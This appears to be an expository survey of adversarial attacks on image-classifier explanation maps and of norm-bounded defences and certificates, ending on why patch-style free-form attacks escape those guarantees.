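# Free-form adversarial attacks on model explanations, and why norm-bounded defences may not cover them

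## Explanations of image models and how they are attacked

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "trailer truck". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network combines them using millions of learned weights, so nobody can find the reasons for a prediction just by reading the weights. Explanation methods try to supply those reasons afterwards. They most often produce an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. When drawn over the picture in colour, the map is called a heatmap.

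People use these heatmaps to judge whether to trust a model. Researchers have known since 2017 that someone who controls the input image can often control its heatmap. Most proposed defences assume that the attacker makes only small changes to the image. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object or repaints part of a scene exceeds that limit and may get past these defences.

### How the maps come about

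The simplest attribution map uses the gradient. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the predicted class on picture $x$. The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast that score changes as the value $x_i$ increases slightly, and a gradient saliency map plots the size of this derivative at every pixel. The map takes little compute to produce, but it has a known weakness. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a feature can matter a great deal to the score and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off at that point.

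Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients around two requirements. A feature that changes the prediction must receive some attribution (sensitivity), and two networks that compute the same function must receive the same attributions (implementation invariance). The method picks a baseline picture $x'$, often plain black, and follows the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real picture:

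$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The attributions add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They depend on the choice of baseline $x'$. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a dog's black nose gets zero attribution even if the prediction depends on it.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works further inside the network. The late layers of a convolutional network hold a stack of activation maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the picture some learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each of them, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions in the grid, and then adds the maps up with those weights:

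$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(u)} \qquad\qquad G^c(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\,A^k(u)\Big)$$

Here $A^k(u)$ is the value of map $k$ at grid position $u$, and $G^c$ is the finished heatmap. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. This removes positions with negative values, which probably belong to some other class. For the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid that software stretches over the whole picture, so the map can locate a cat but not its stripes. The score $y^c$ can be for a class, a word in a caption, or the answer to a question about the picture.

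CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, allows a different kind of map. It produces one vector for a text and one for each square patch of a picture. A patch–text similarity map scores each patch by the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for a phrase such as "bench". Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, divide a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, so each map has 49 scores.

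Some systems explain their predictions in words rather than heatmaps, for example with a sentence that names the armrest and the slats as the reason for "bench". Noppel and Wressnegger list such text as a possible form of explanation in *SoK*, their systematization of attacks on explanations. Sentences have no pixel scores, so comparing them requires comparing their meanings, and the tools for heatmaps do not apply.

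### The size of a change

Research on attacks needs a rule for how far the attacker may alter the picture, usually a limit on the $l_p$ norm of $\delta$, the new picture minus the old. For $p \geq 1$ the norm is $(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For example, if a greyscale picture of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9), then $\delta$ is (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

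| Norm | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | how many values change (a norm only by courtesy) | 2 |
| l_1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| l_2 | the square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| l_infinity | the largest single change | 0.4 |

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm is at most a fixed radius ε. Under l_infinity with ε = 8/255, every value in a photograph may change by up to about 3% of its range, which people rarely notice. Turning one black pixel white far exceeds that limit, but people would rarely notice that either.

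### The first attacks on heatmaps

In 2016, adversarial images were designed to change a model's predicted label, not its explanation map. Selvaraju and colleagues counted robustness to such images among Grad-CAM's merits that year. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) introduced the first attack on the explanation itself, according to Baniecki and Biecek's survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023). The attack searches for the change to an image that alters the map most while keeping the l_infinity norm of the change within ε and the predicted label the same. It takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases the difference between the maps fastest, and trims the change back whenever it exceeds the limit. Among the images that still have the original label, it keeps the one whose map changed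 most.

In a network built from ReLU units, the gradient is constant over small regions, so its own derivative is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus during the search, then tested the resulting image on the original network. In one example, with ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attack moved the relevance from a trailer truck to the cloud above it without changing the label "trailer truck". Over 512 ImageNet photographs, the attack worked against simple gradients, integrated gradients and a third method called DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

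They point out that the saliency method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both pictures, and that the sensitivity itself changes sharply between them. Whether the second heatmap is "false" therefore depends on what the reader takes it to mean, and most readers take it to mean something about the truck.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went from disturbing the map to dictating it. With $h$ for the map, $h^t$ for any target map and $g$ for the network's full output, their attack minimizes

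$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the heatmap towards the target, the second keeps the output close to the original, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In one example, a picture of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The attack was tested on six explanation methods with 100 images each. No label changed, and the median shift in the output was around 0.001. The paper traced the problem to the sharp curvature of the network's output surface, which also suggested smoothing as a defence.

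Babadi and Karimipour have since moved CLIP's similarity maps in the same way, for instance from a bench to the wall behind it. Their evidence that the prediction stays the same is uneven. They report that class probabilities shift by no more than 0.004 on average, but in their own comparison a standard attack flipped the label with a shift of only 0.0015. Their evidence is firmer in two cases, an airplane and a cat, where they checked the label directly and found it unchanged.

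### Comparing two heatmaps

Claims like these rest on a measure of how much a map has changed, and three are common. Top-k intersection takes the k highest-scoring pixels before and after the attack and counts the share that appears in both sets. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either set, so it gives a lower figure for the same maps. If 300 of the top 1,000 pixels survive, the top-k intersection is 0.30 and the IoU is 300/1,700, or about 0.18. Spearman's rank correlation uses every pixel. It ranks all $n$ of them in both maps, takes the difference in rank $d_i$ for each, and (if there are no ties) computes

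$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise of size 8 left less than 30% overlap among the top 1,000 pixels, although the overall shape of the map barely changed. The distance the map's centre of mass moved agreed better with what people see. A low overlap after an attack therefore means little unless it is compared with the overlap after random noise of the same size.

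The measures can also disagree. When Babadi and Karimipour attacked the largest of their three CLIP versions, the top-k IoU fell to 0.47 but the rank correlation stayed at 0.77. In another test, they removed the part of the attack meant to move the heatmap. The IoU was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the complete attack. A lower IoU means more movement, so the heatmap moved more without that part, although they describe the result the other way round. Heatmaps also differ without any attacker. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

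### Three things an attacker may want

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks that take the explanation into account by their effect on the prediction and the explanation. The dog with the cat's heatmap is a prediction-preserving attack, which changes the explanation but not the prediction. An explanation-preserving attack does the opposite. For example, an attacker could alter a picture of a stop sign so that the classifier returns "speed limit" but the heatmap still highlights the face of the sign. An analyst who checks the heatmap for signs of tampering would find none. A dual attack changes both. For example, an attacker could flip the label by altering one small region and also push relevance away from that region, because an accurate heatmap would highlight it.

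An attacker who changes the explanation can aim for a fixed target map, a map as far as possible from the original, or one that depends on the image, such as the image's own heatmap inverted. The attacker may also tamper with the model or the whole system instead of the input, but attacks that use patches, repainted scenes or physical objects change the input.

A defence that keeps heatmaps stable under small changes to the image hinders an attacker who wants to alter the explanation while preserving the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger note that it also helps an attacker who wants to alter the prediction while preserving the explanation, because that attacker needs the heatmap to stay the same.

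### Who reads explanations, and what a false one could cost

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, describe how the choice of attack depends on who reads the explanation. In a self-driving car nobody has time to look at a heatmap, so the attacker only needs a wrong output. A developer who later investigates the error will look at the heatmap, and a plausible one can justify the error or hide undesirable behaviour in the model. A reader with no expertise will accept almost anything. An expert will notice a wrong label, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguity. In a picture with two objects, for example, the attacker can pair the wrong label with a heatmap that highlights the less important object.

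Sometimes the explanation matters more than the prediction. A bank's model may correctly reject a loan but give the wrong reason, so the applicant fixes the wrong thing. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model's heatmap to choose where to take a biopsy. Babadi and Karimipour describe a system that correctly finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray but highlights an irrelevant area, so the radiologist doubts the diagnosis and treatment is delayed. Baniecki and Biecek mention systems that help judges decide on bail. Attribution methods are now standard for interpreting malware and intrusion classifiers, according to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), although the methods' reliability under attack is disputed.

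These arguments are about what could happen. The X-ray case is hypothetical, and the experiments behind it used everyday photographs. The loan and bail cases do not involve images. Still, these examples show why an unchanged label offers little reassurance when someone acts on the explanation.

### Free-form attacks

A small norm is a convenient limit, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that few real attackers have any reason to respect it. It gives the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, as long as the fight stays watchable, because viewers do not mind these changes and nobody compares the stream with the original pixel by pixel.

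Gilmer and colleagues rank attackers by how much they must preserve. The most constrained must make the altered picture indistinguishable from the original. Less constrained attackers must keep the same content, produce something that looks like a real input and would not arouse suspicion, or include some required payload. The least constrained can use any input. Attackers are also limited by their tools, since an attacker in the physical world has to make the object and get it in front of the camera.

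A free-form attack is limited by something other than a small l_p distance. An adversarial patch can change the picture in any way, but only within a given region. Inpainting fills a region with newly generated content, which must also fit its surroundings. A printed object must use colours that a printer can produce and must still work when the distance, angle and light change. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists other kinds, including elastic deformations of the picture and attacks in which the attacker only chooses the camera's viewpoint. Some limit is needed because an attacker without one could swap in a different photograph, and a change in the heatmap would then be unsurprising.

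Free-form and norm-bounded attacks overlap somewhat. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes at most 2,500 pixels, so it satisfies an l_0 bound of 2,500, and Noppel and Wressnegger point out this link. But the same bound also allows changes to 2,500 pixels scattered across the image, which nobody could print on a sticker. Anyone can compute the norm of a free-form change afterwards, but that norm was not the limit the attacker worked under.

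## How norm-bounded explanation defences work

Norm-bounded defences assume that the attacker can make only small changes to the image, as measured by an $l_p$ norm. If an attribution map changes slowly as the image changes, these attacks cannot change the map much. Some defences train the network so that its maps change slowly. Others provide a certificate, which is a proof that the map cannot change by more than a stated amount.

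### What counts as a robust explanation

Let $h(x)$ be the attribution map of picture $x$, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\varepsilon$ the radius. The explanation is robust at $x$, with tolerance $\tau$, if

$$D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ is some distance between maps. Many versions count only changes that leave the predicted class alone, because a picture that the network now labels "cat" ought to get a cat's map. Such a version covers prediction-preserving attacks but not dual attacks.

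Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a rate. For every $x'$ within the radius, they require

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2 \le K\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant $K$. With $K = 5$, a change of size 0.1 can move the map by at most 0.5, and a change of size 0.01 by at most 0.05. A fixed tolerance is more lenient for small changes to the picture, since it allows even the tiniest change to move the map by as much as $\tau$.

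Researchers also differ on what $D$ should ignore. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) treats two maps as the same if one is a positive multiple of the other, because this scaling doesn't change the relative importance of the pixels.

### Why curvature matters

For a gradient map, $h(x) = \nabla f(x)$, and the second derivatives of $f$ determine how fast the map changes. They form a matrix called the Hessian, $H$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which pixel $i$'s score changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. Adding up these changes along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$ gives

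$$\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)=\int_0^1 H\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\,(x'-x)\,dt$$

and therefore

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \|x'-x\|_2\int_0^1 \big\|H\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\big\|_2\,dt$$

Here $\|H\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If this norm never exceeds $K$ within the radius, the map satisfies the Lipschitz condition with that $K$. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so nobody can manipulate its gradient map, as *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* notes. But a linear model also gives every picture the same map.

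A model's saliency map can be unstable even when its score changes slowly. The function $|x|$ never changes faster than its input, yet its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A ReLU network can compute $|x|$ exactly, so it is a counterexample to the first theorem of Wang and colleagues, which infers a stable saliency map from a slowly changing score. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and its saliency map changes only at the boundaries between them. The Hessian is undefined at those boundaries and zero everywhere else.

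A single-layer model shows what a designer can adjust. Take $f(x) = a(w\cdot x)$, with weights $w$ and a smooth activation function $a$. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \sup_z|a''(z)|\;\|w\|_2^2\;\|x'-x\|_2$$

For softplus, $a(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, the second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. With $\|w\|_2 = 1$, an input change of size 0.1 therefore moves the explanation map by at most 0.25 when $\beta = 10$ and by at most 0.025 when $\beta = 1$. Halving the weights cuts the bound to a quarter, but it also halves the map. For integrated gradients, the bound has an extra term for the slope of $a$, and its curvature term grows with the distance between the image and the baseline. Real networks have many layers, so these formulas motivate the defences but don't certify them.

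### Training for lower curvature

The easiest defence is to replace ReLU with softplus. Ghorbani's attack relied on the same swap, but the swap helps the defender when $\beta$ is small. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowers the other factor in the bound.

A more direct approach is to penalize the Hessian during training. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the full matrix has over 22 billion entries, so in practice people estimate its magnitude. They compute the gradient at $x$ and at a point a tiny step away, then divide the difference by the length of the step. This measures the curvature in only one direction, usually the one given by the signs of the gradient.

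Smooth surface regularization, from Wang and colleagues, penalizes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which corresponds to the worst direction. The Hessian of a ReLU network's score is zero almost everywhere, so they use the Hessian of the training loss instead. The loss does curve, because it passes the scores through a softmax, and a closed formula exists for its Hessian:

$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

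$W$ holds the gradients of all the class scores, and $p$ holds the class probabilities. The formula describes the curvature within one region where the network is linear. It leaves out the jumps in the gradient at the boundaries between regions, so the penalty can only affect those jumps indirectly. Wang and colleagues still report consistently more robust maps without a significant loss of accuracy.

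SmoothGrad, an existing attribution method, was also tested as a defence that needs no retraining. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times and averages the gradients. The result equals the plain gradient of a blurred version of the score function. If the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the Lipschitz constant of the attribution map is at most $2F/\sigma^2$ everywhere. For a probability, $F = 1$, so $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a bound of 200 and $\sigma = 0.5$ gives 8. But when pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ obscures the picture.

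Wang and colleagues tested this defence with ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and on a set of flower photographs, and with a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They ran Ghorbani's and Dombrowski's attacks at $l_\infty$ radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, using 500 pictures from each of the two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a variant with uniform noise were more robust than plain gradients and integrated gradients on most measures. They also found that on smoother networks, an attack made for one attribution method was less likely to work on another.

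Robust attribution regularization, which Jiefeng Chen's group proposed in 2019, searches for the worst case instead of estimating curvature. In every training step, an inner loop looks for the nearby picture whose map differs most from the original's, and the training then penalizes that difference. The original works with integrated gradients. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, restate it for plain gradients:

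$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(x) + \alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x+\delta)\big\|_1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The inner loop needs softplus for the same reason Ghorbani's attack did. It is also slow, and it trains the network only against the changes its search finds.

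### Keeping the top pixels on top

All of these methods limit a distance between whole maps, but people mostly look at the brightest spots. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two altered maps. The one closer to the original in $l_2$ distance kept only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

Their method, R2ET, therefore works on rankings. Let $\Delta_{ij}(x) = h_i(x)-h_j(x)$ be the gap between a pixel $i$ in the top $k$ and a pixel $j$ outside it. An attacker who wants to push $i$ out of the top must make some such gap negative. The "thickness" $\Theta_{ij}$ of the pair is the average gap along the lines from $x$ to nearby pictures. Computing it during training would be too expensive, so R2ET uses a lower bound:

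$$\Theta_{ij} \ge \Delta_{ij}(x)-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2$$

$H_i$ is row $i$ of the Hessian, the rate of change of pixel $i$'s score. The bound rises if the gaps get wider or if the curvature falls, so the training objective rewards both:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(x)-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\Delta_{ij}(x)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|_2$$

With $\lambda_1 = 0$, this is the older Hessian penalty. The two extra terms require two additional backward passes per picture. By comparison, earlier adversarial training for explanations used 40 search steps per picture, according to Chen, Guo and colleagues in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, the 2024 version of the work.

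The 2024 version also derives a safe radius. No top pixel can swap places with a pixel outside the top as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \min_{i,j}\frac{\Delta_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|_2}$$

If the smallest gap is 0.02 and the denominator is 0.4, the ranking is safe against changes within a radius of 0.05. Chen and colleagues conclude that R2ET obstructs all attacks, which has to mean all attacks within this radius. The denominator is a maximum over every nearby picture, and R2ET's training never computes it. So the user gets a network whose radius is probably larger than before, but doesn't know the radius for any particular picture.

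The 2022 version tested several defences against two attacks with an $l_2$ limit. One attack maximizes the distance between the maps, and the other directly shrinks the gaps between top pixels and the rest. The choice of attack mattered a great deal on a dataset of brain networks, where an undefended model kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the distance attack and 45.5% under the ranking attack. The two attacks gave much closer results on images. The figures below show the percentage of the top 50 pixels that stayed in the top 50 under the ranking attack on images. The MNIST network compares pairs of handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18.

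| Training | MNIST pairs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Weight decay | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| Softplus | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| One-step adversarial training | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 85.2 | 77.1 |
| R2ET, gaps only | 82.8 | 67.3 |
| R2ET, gaps and Hessian | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| R2ET-mm, gaps and Hessian | 85.3 | 78.0 |

R2ET-mm is a variant that compares only the weakest of the top pixels with the strongest of the others. Chen and colleagues write that defences based on curvature alone usually do badly, but on images the estimated Hessian penalty came within a point of the best result in both columns. Softplus and weight decay had almost no effect. The adversarial training result deserves little weight, because Chen and colleagues used a fast version with a single search step, which they describe as unstable.

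### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Standard adversarial training is meant to protect the model's prediction. Each training step looks for the change within the radius that raises the classification loss most, then trains the network on the changed picture. This training also affects explanations. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that, for one class of loss functions, training for stable integrated gradients is the same as adversarial training with an $l_\infty$ radius.

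The 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues combines adversarial training with a blur inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they insert a small module that takes the activation maps $A$, blurs each with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter $G$, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result back to the original:

$$A_{new} = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

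The blur is based on the idea that fine-grained variation in the early activations causes rapid changes in the gradient. The experiments used three versions of each network (ordinary, adversarially trained, and adversarially trained with the blur), trained on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Stability is measured here by relative output stability. Computing it involves finding a nearby picture with the same label, then dividing the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw class scores. A lower value means a more stable map. The table gives the values for plain gradient maps, over 1,000 pictures that all three versions of the network classified correctly.

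| Dataset and training radius | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | accuracy under attack (%) | 9.5 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| | relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | accuracy under attack (%) | 4.8 | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| | relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
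| ImageNette, 1/255 | accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | accuracy under attack (%) | 1.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 |
| | relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues read this as a trade-off: adversarial training makes the maps sparser but less stable relative to the output, and the blur repairs some of the damage. On CIFAR-10 the repair is 0.01, and in none of the three cases does it bring the network back to the level of ordinary training. The same holds for integrated gradients in their main results. (Their comparison of filters gives a different value for CIFAR-10, 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would put the blurred network slightly ahead of the ordinary one at 4.25.)

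The trade-off may also come partly from the measure, a ratio whose denominator is the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is supposed to reduce that change, and if it does, the ratio rises even when the map changes no more than before. The numerator has a similar problem, since it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score. Sparse maps have many scores near zero, so even small changes to those pixels can make the numerator large.

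A second test compared the maps before and after adding Gaussian noise to the picture. Adversarial training made the maps more stable by structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, and the blur made them more stable still, most of all on ImageNette. But random noise is a much weaker test than an attack optimized against the map, and the study did not include an attack of that kind on the explanations. In a survey of 65 graduate students, 58% found the blurred network's maps the most comprehensible of the three, which is evidence about readability more than robustness.

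### Certificates from interval bounds

None of the training methods so far can be used to determine what the worst attack on a given picture could do. Wicker and colleagues compute an answer in four steps, tracking ranges of values instead of single values.

1. Replace the picture with a box, in which every pixel value may lie anywhere between $x_i-\varepsilon$ and $x_i+\varepsilon$. This is exactly the set of changes that an $l_\infty$ limit allows.
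2. Push the box forward through the network. For each unit in each layer, compute the lowest and highest value it could take.
3. Go backward, as in an ordinary gradient computation, but with ranges. A ReLU that is always on has slope 1, one that is always off has slope 0, and one that could be either has a slope somewhere from 0 to 1.
4. The result is a lowest and a highest possible gradient for every pixel. Every map that an attacker could reach lies between them.

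A toy network with two inputs shows how this works:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.75)$$

At the input (0.5, 0.3) both units are on, with values 0.2 and 0.05, and the gradient is (3, −1). If each input varies by up to 0.05, the first unit ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and stays on, while the second ranges from −0.05 to 0.15 and might switch off. The gradient for $x_1$ therefore lies between 2 and 3, and the gradient for $x_2$ between −2 and −1. Because the gradient for $x_2$ stays negative, no attacker within this radius can make $x_2$ look like evidence in favour of the class.

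With a radius of 0.11, the first unit might switch off as well. The computed range for $x_1$ grows to between 0 and 3, and for $x_2$ to between −2 and 1. For $x_1$ to reach 0, both units would have to switch off together, which no input in the box makes them do. Its true minimum is 1. Interval bounds never miss an attack, but they may fail to certify a robust map, and in a deep network they get looser with each layer.

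To turn the ranges into a certificate against a target map, Wicker and colleagues pick the reachable gradient closest to the target. If that gradient is too far away to count as a match, no attack can succeed. For an attacker with no particular target, they pick the reachable gradient farthest from the original and check that it is still close enough. The whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes.

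Because the calculation takes so little computation, they also build it into training by adding the total width of the gradient ranges to the loss. A width of zero would mean the gradient is constant throughout the box, so the training pushes the network to be linear around each example. On small chest X-rays, ordinary training gave an average width of 10.2. Training for certified predictions cut it to 0.026, and their own method gave widths about 100 times smaller still.

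Their image tests used 28 by 28 pixel pictures. On MNIST they defined 20 target maps, each a small bright square near a corner, and checked whether any change within the radius could produce one. For fully connected networks, no change could, even at a radius of 1.0 on pixel values from 0 to 1. A box that size contains every possible picture, including every patch and every repainted digit, so here the certificate also covers free-form attacks. But it rules out only those 20 targets, on a network whose training pushes it towards a single fixed map. Each 0.01 added to the training radius also reduced accuracy by about 2%.

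They also trained convolutional networks on small medical images, with a training radius of 0.01 and a test radius of 0.025. Only their training method gave useful certificates. It reduced accuracy by 5% on skin lesions, 3% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, and 20% on blood cells. On the X-rays, the network with standard training also withstood most attacks, but the interval method could certify almost nothing about it. Either the bounds were too loose or the attacks were too weak, and the experiment doesn't show which. The bounds become useless on a large network such as VGG16.

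### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works on large networks because it never looks inside them. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times, runs the whole system on each noisy copy, and takes a vote. Moving the picture by $\delta$ only shifts the centre of the noise, so most of the noisy copies from before remain about as likely as they were. If some outcome has probability $p$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around $x$, then around $x+\delta$ its probability is at least

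$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a plus sign instead of the minus, the same formula gives an upper limit. An outcome that wins the vote keeps its majority as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Levine and colleagues first applied this to explanations in 2019, according to *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025). They used a version of SmoothGrad that keeps only the largest entries of each noisy copy's gradient map before averaging. If the resulting scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula limits how far each can move. Suppose one pixel scores 0.9 and another 0.3. After a change of size $0.5\sigma$, the first still scores at least 0.78 and the second at most 0.49, so their order cannot change. After a change of size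 $\sigma$, the limits are 0.61 and 0.68, so their order could flip. Counting the pixels that cannot drop out of the top $k$ gives a guaranteed minimum for the top-k intersection.

Later work tightened the bound and extended it from the $l_2$ norm to other $l_p$ norms. Each certificate was still a single number per picture. A radiologist given a guarantee that at least 60% of the top pixels will survive cannot tell from it whether those include the pixels on the lung.

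Anani and colleagues certify each pixel of a heatmap separately, and their approach works with any attribution method. They treat the heatmap as a segmentation, an image in which every pixel has a class. They make 100 noisy copies of the input image, compute a heatmap for each, and mark the top K% of pixels in each heatmap as 1 and the rest as 0. A pixel is certified as "important" or "unimportant" if it gets the same mark in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Because they have only 100 copies, they use a statistical test to decide whether a pixel meets this threshold, with an error probability of 0.001. The remaining pixels stay uncertified and appear in grey. The guarantee applies to the map that combines these marks, not to the heatmap that the attribution method would normally produce.

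The noise level is 0.15, and since $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is about 0.67, the certified radius is 0.10. Tests with more noise gave radii of 0.17 and 0.22, but most methods then certified fewer pixels. A stricter threshold would also increase the radius, but at 95% no pixel was certified. With 100 copies, none could have been, because even if the true share were only 95%, a unanimous vote would occur by chance with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, which is above the permitted 0.001.

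The evaluation covered 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16, on 100 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Two of the networks had classified all 100 photographs with high confidence, which probably makes the results look better than they otherwise would. For maps computed at the level of input pixels, almost no pixels received a certificate with integrated gradients. The two best methods were layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation, since 6,000 random masks for each of 100 noisy copies make 600,000 runs of the network per photograph.

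Maps computed at the last layer, such as those of Grad-CAM, were consistently more stable, but stable maps were not always informative. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients had some of the highest certification rates, but their maps were a nearly constant grid whatever the picture showed. Anani and colleagues showed this with a second test, in which they tiled four photographs of different classes into one picture and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the right photograph. Plain gradients at the last layer did no better than chance. LRP, RISE and a similar masking method called occlusion were almost perfect when K was 10%.

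On pixel values from 0 to 1, an $l_2$ radius of 0.10 is enough to change about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255. Anani, Wicker, Bhusal and their respective colleagues did not test patches, inpainted edits or physical objects.

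## Where a norm-bounded guarantee stops

A certificate for an attribution map covers only a stated set of input changes, usually a norm ball. A printed patch changes the input in a way that falls outside this set, so the certificate does not bound how much the patch can alter the map.

The certificate doesn't show whether a patch outside its bound will succeed. A linear model has the same gradient map for every picture, so no patch can change that map, even if the model is certified only for changes of up to 0.10. Another model could match the linear one on all pictures within 0.10 of the original but differ from it further out. It would get the same certificate, but a patch might change its map in any way.

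In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the related point that a classifier's robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Training on heavily altered pictures may produce a model that is hard to fool but whose robustness can't be proved. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but its certified radii are tiny if its examples lie close to the boundary between classes.

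### How far away a patch is

On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about 8.2% of the area and has 12,288 values. If each of them changes by 0.5, the $l_2$ distance from the original is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = 0.5\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 55.4$$

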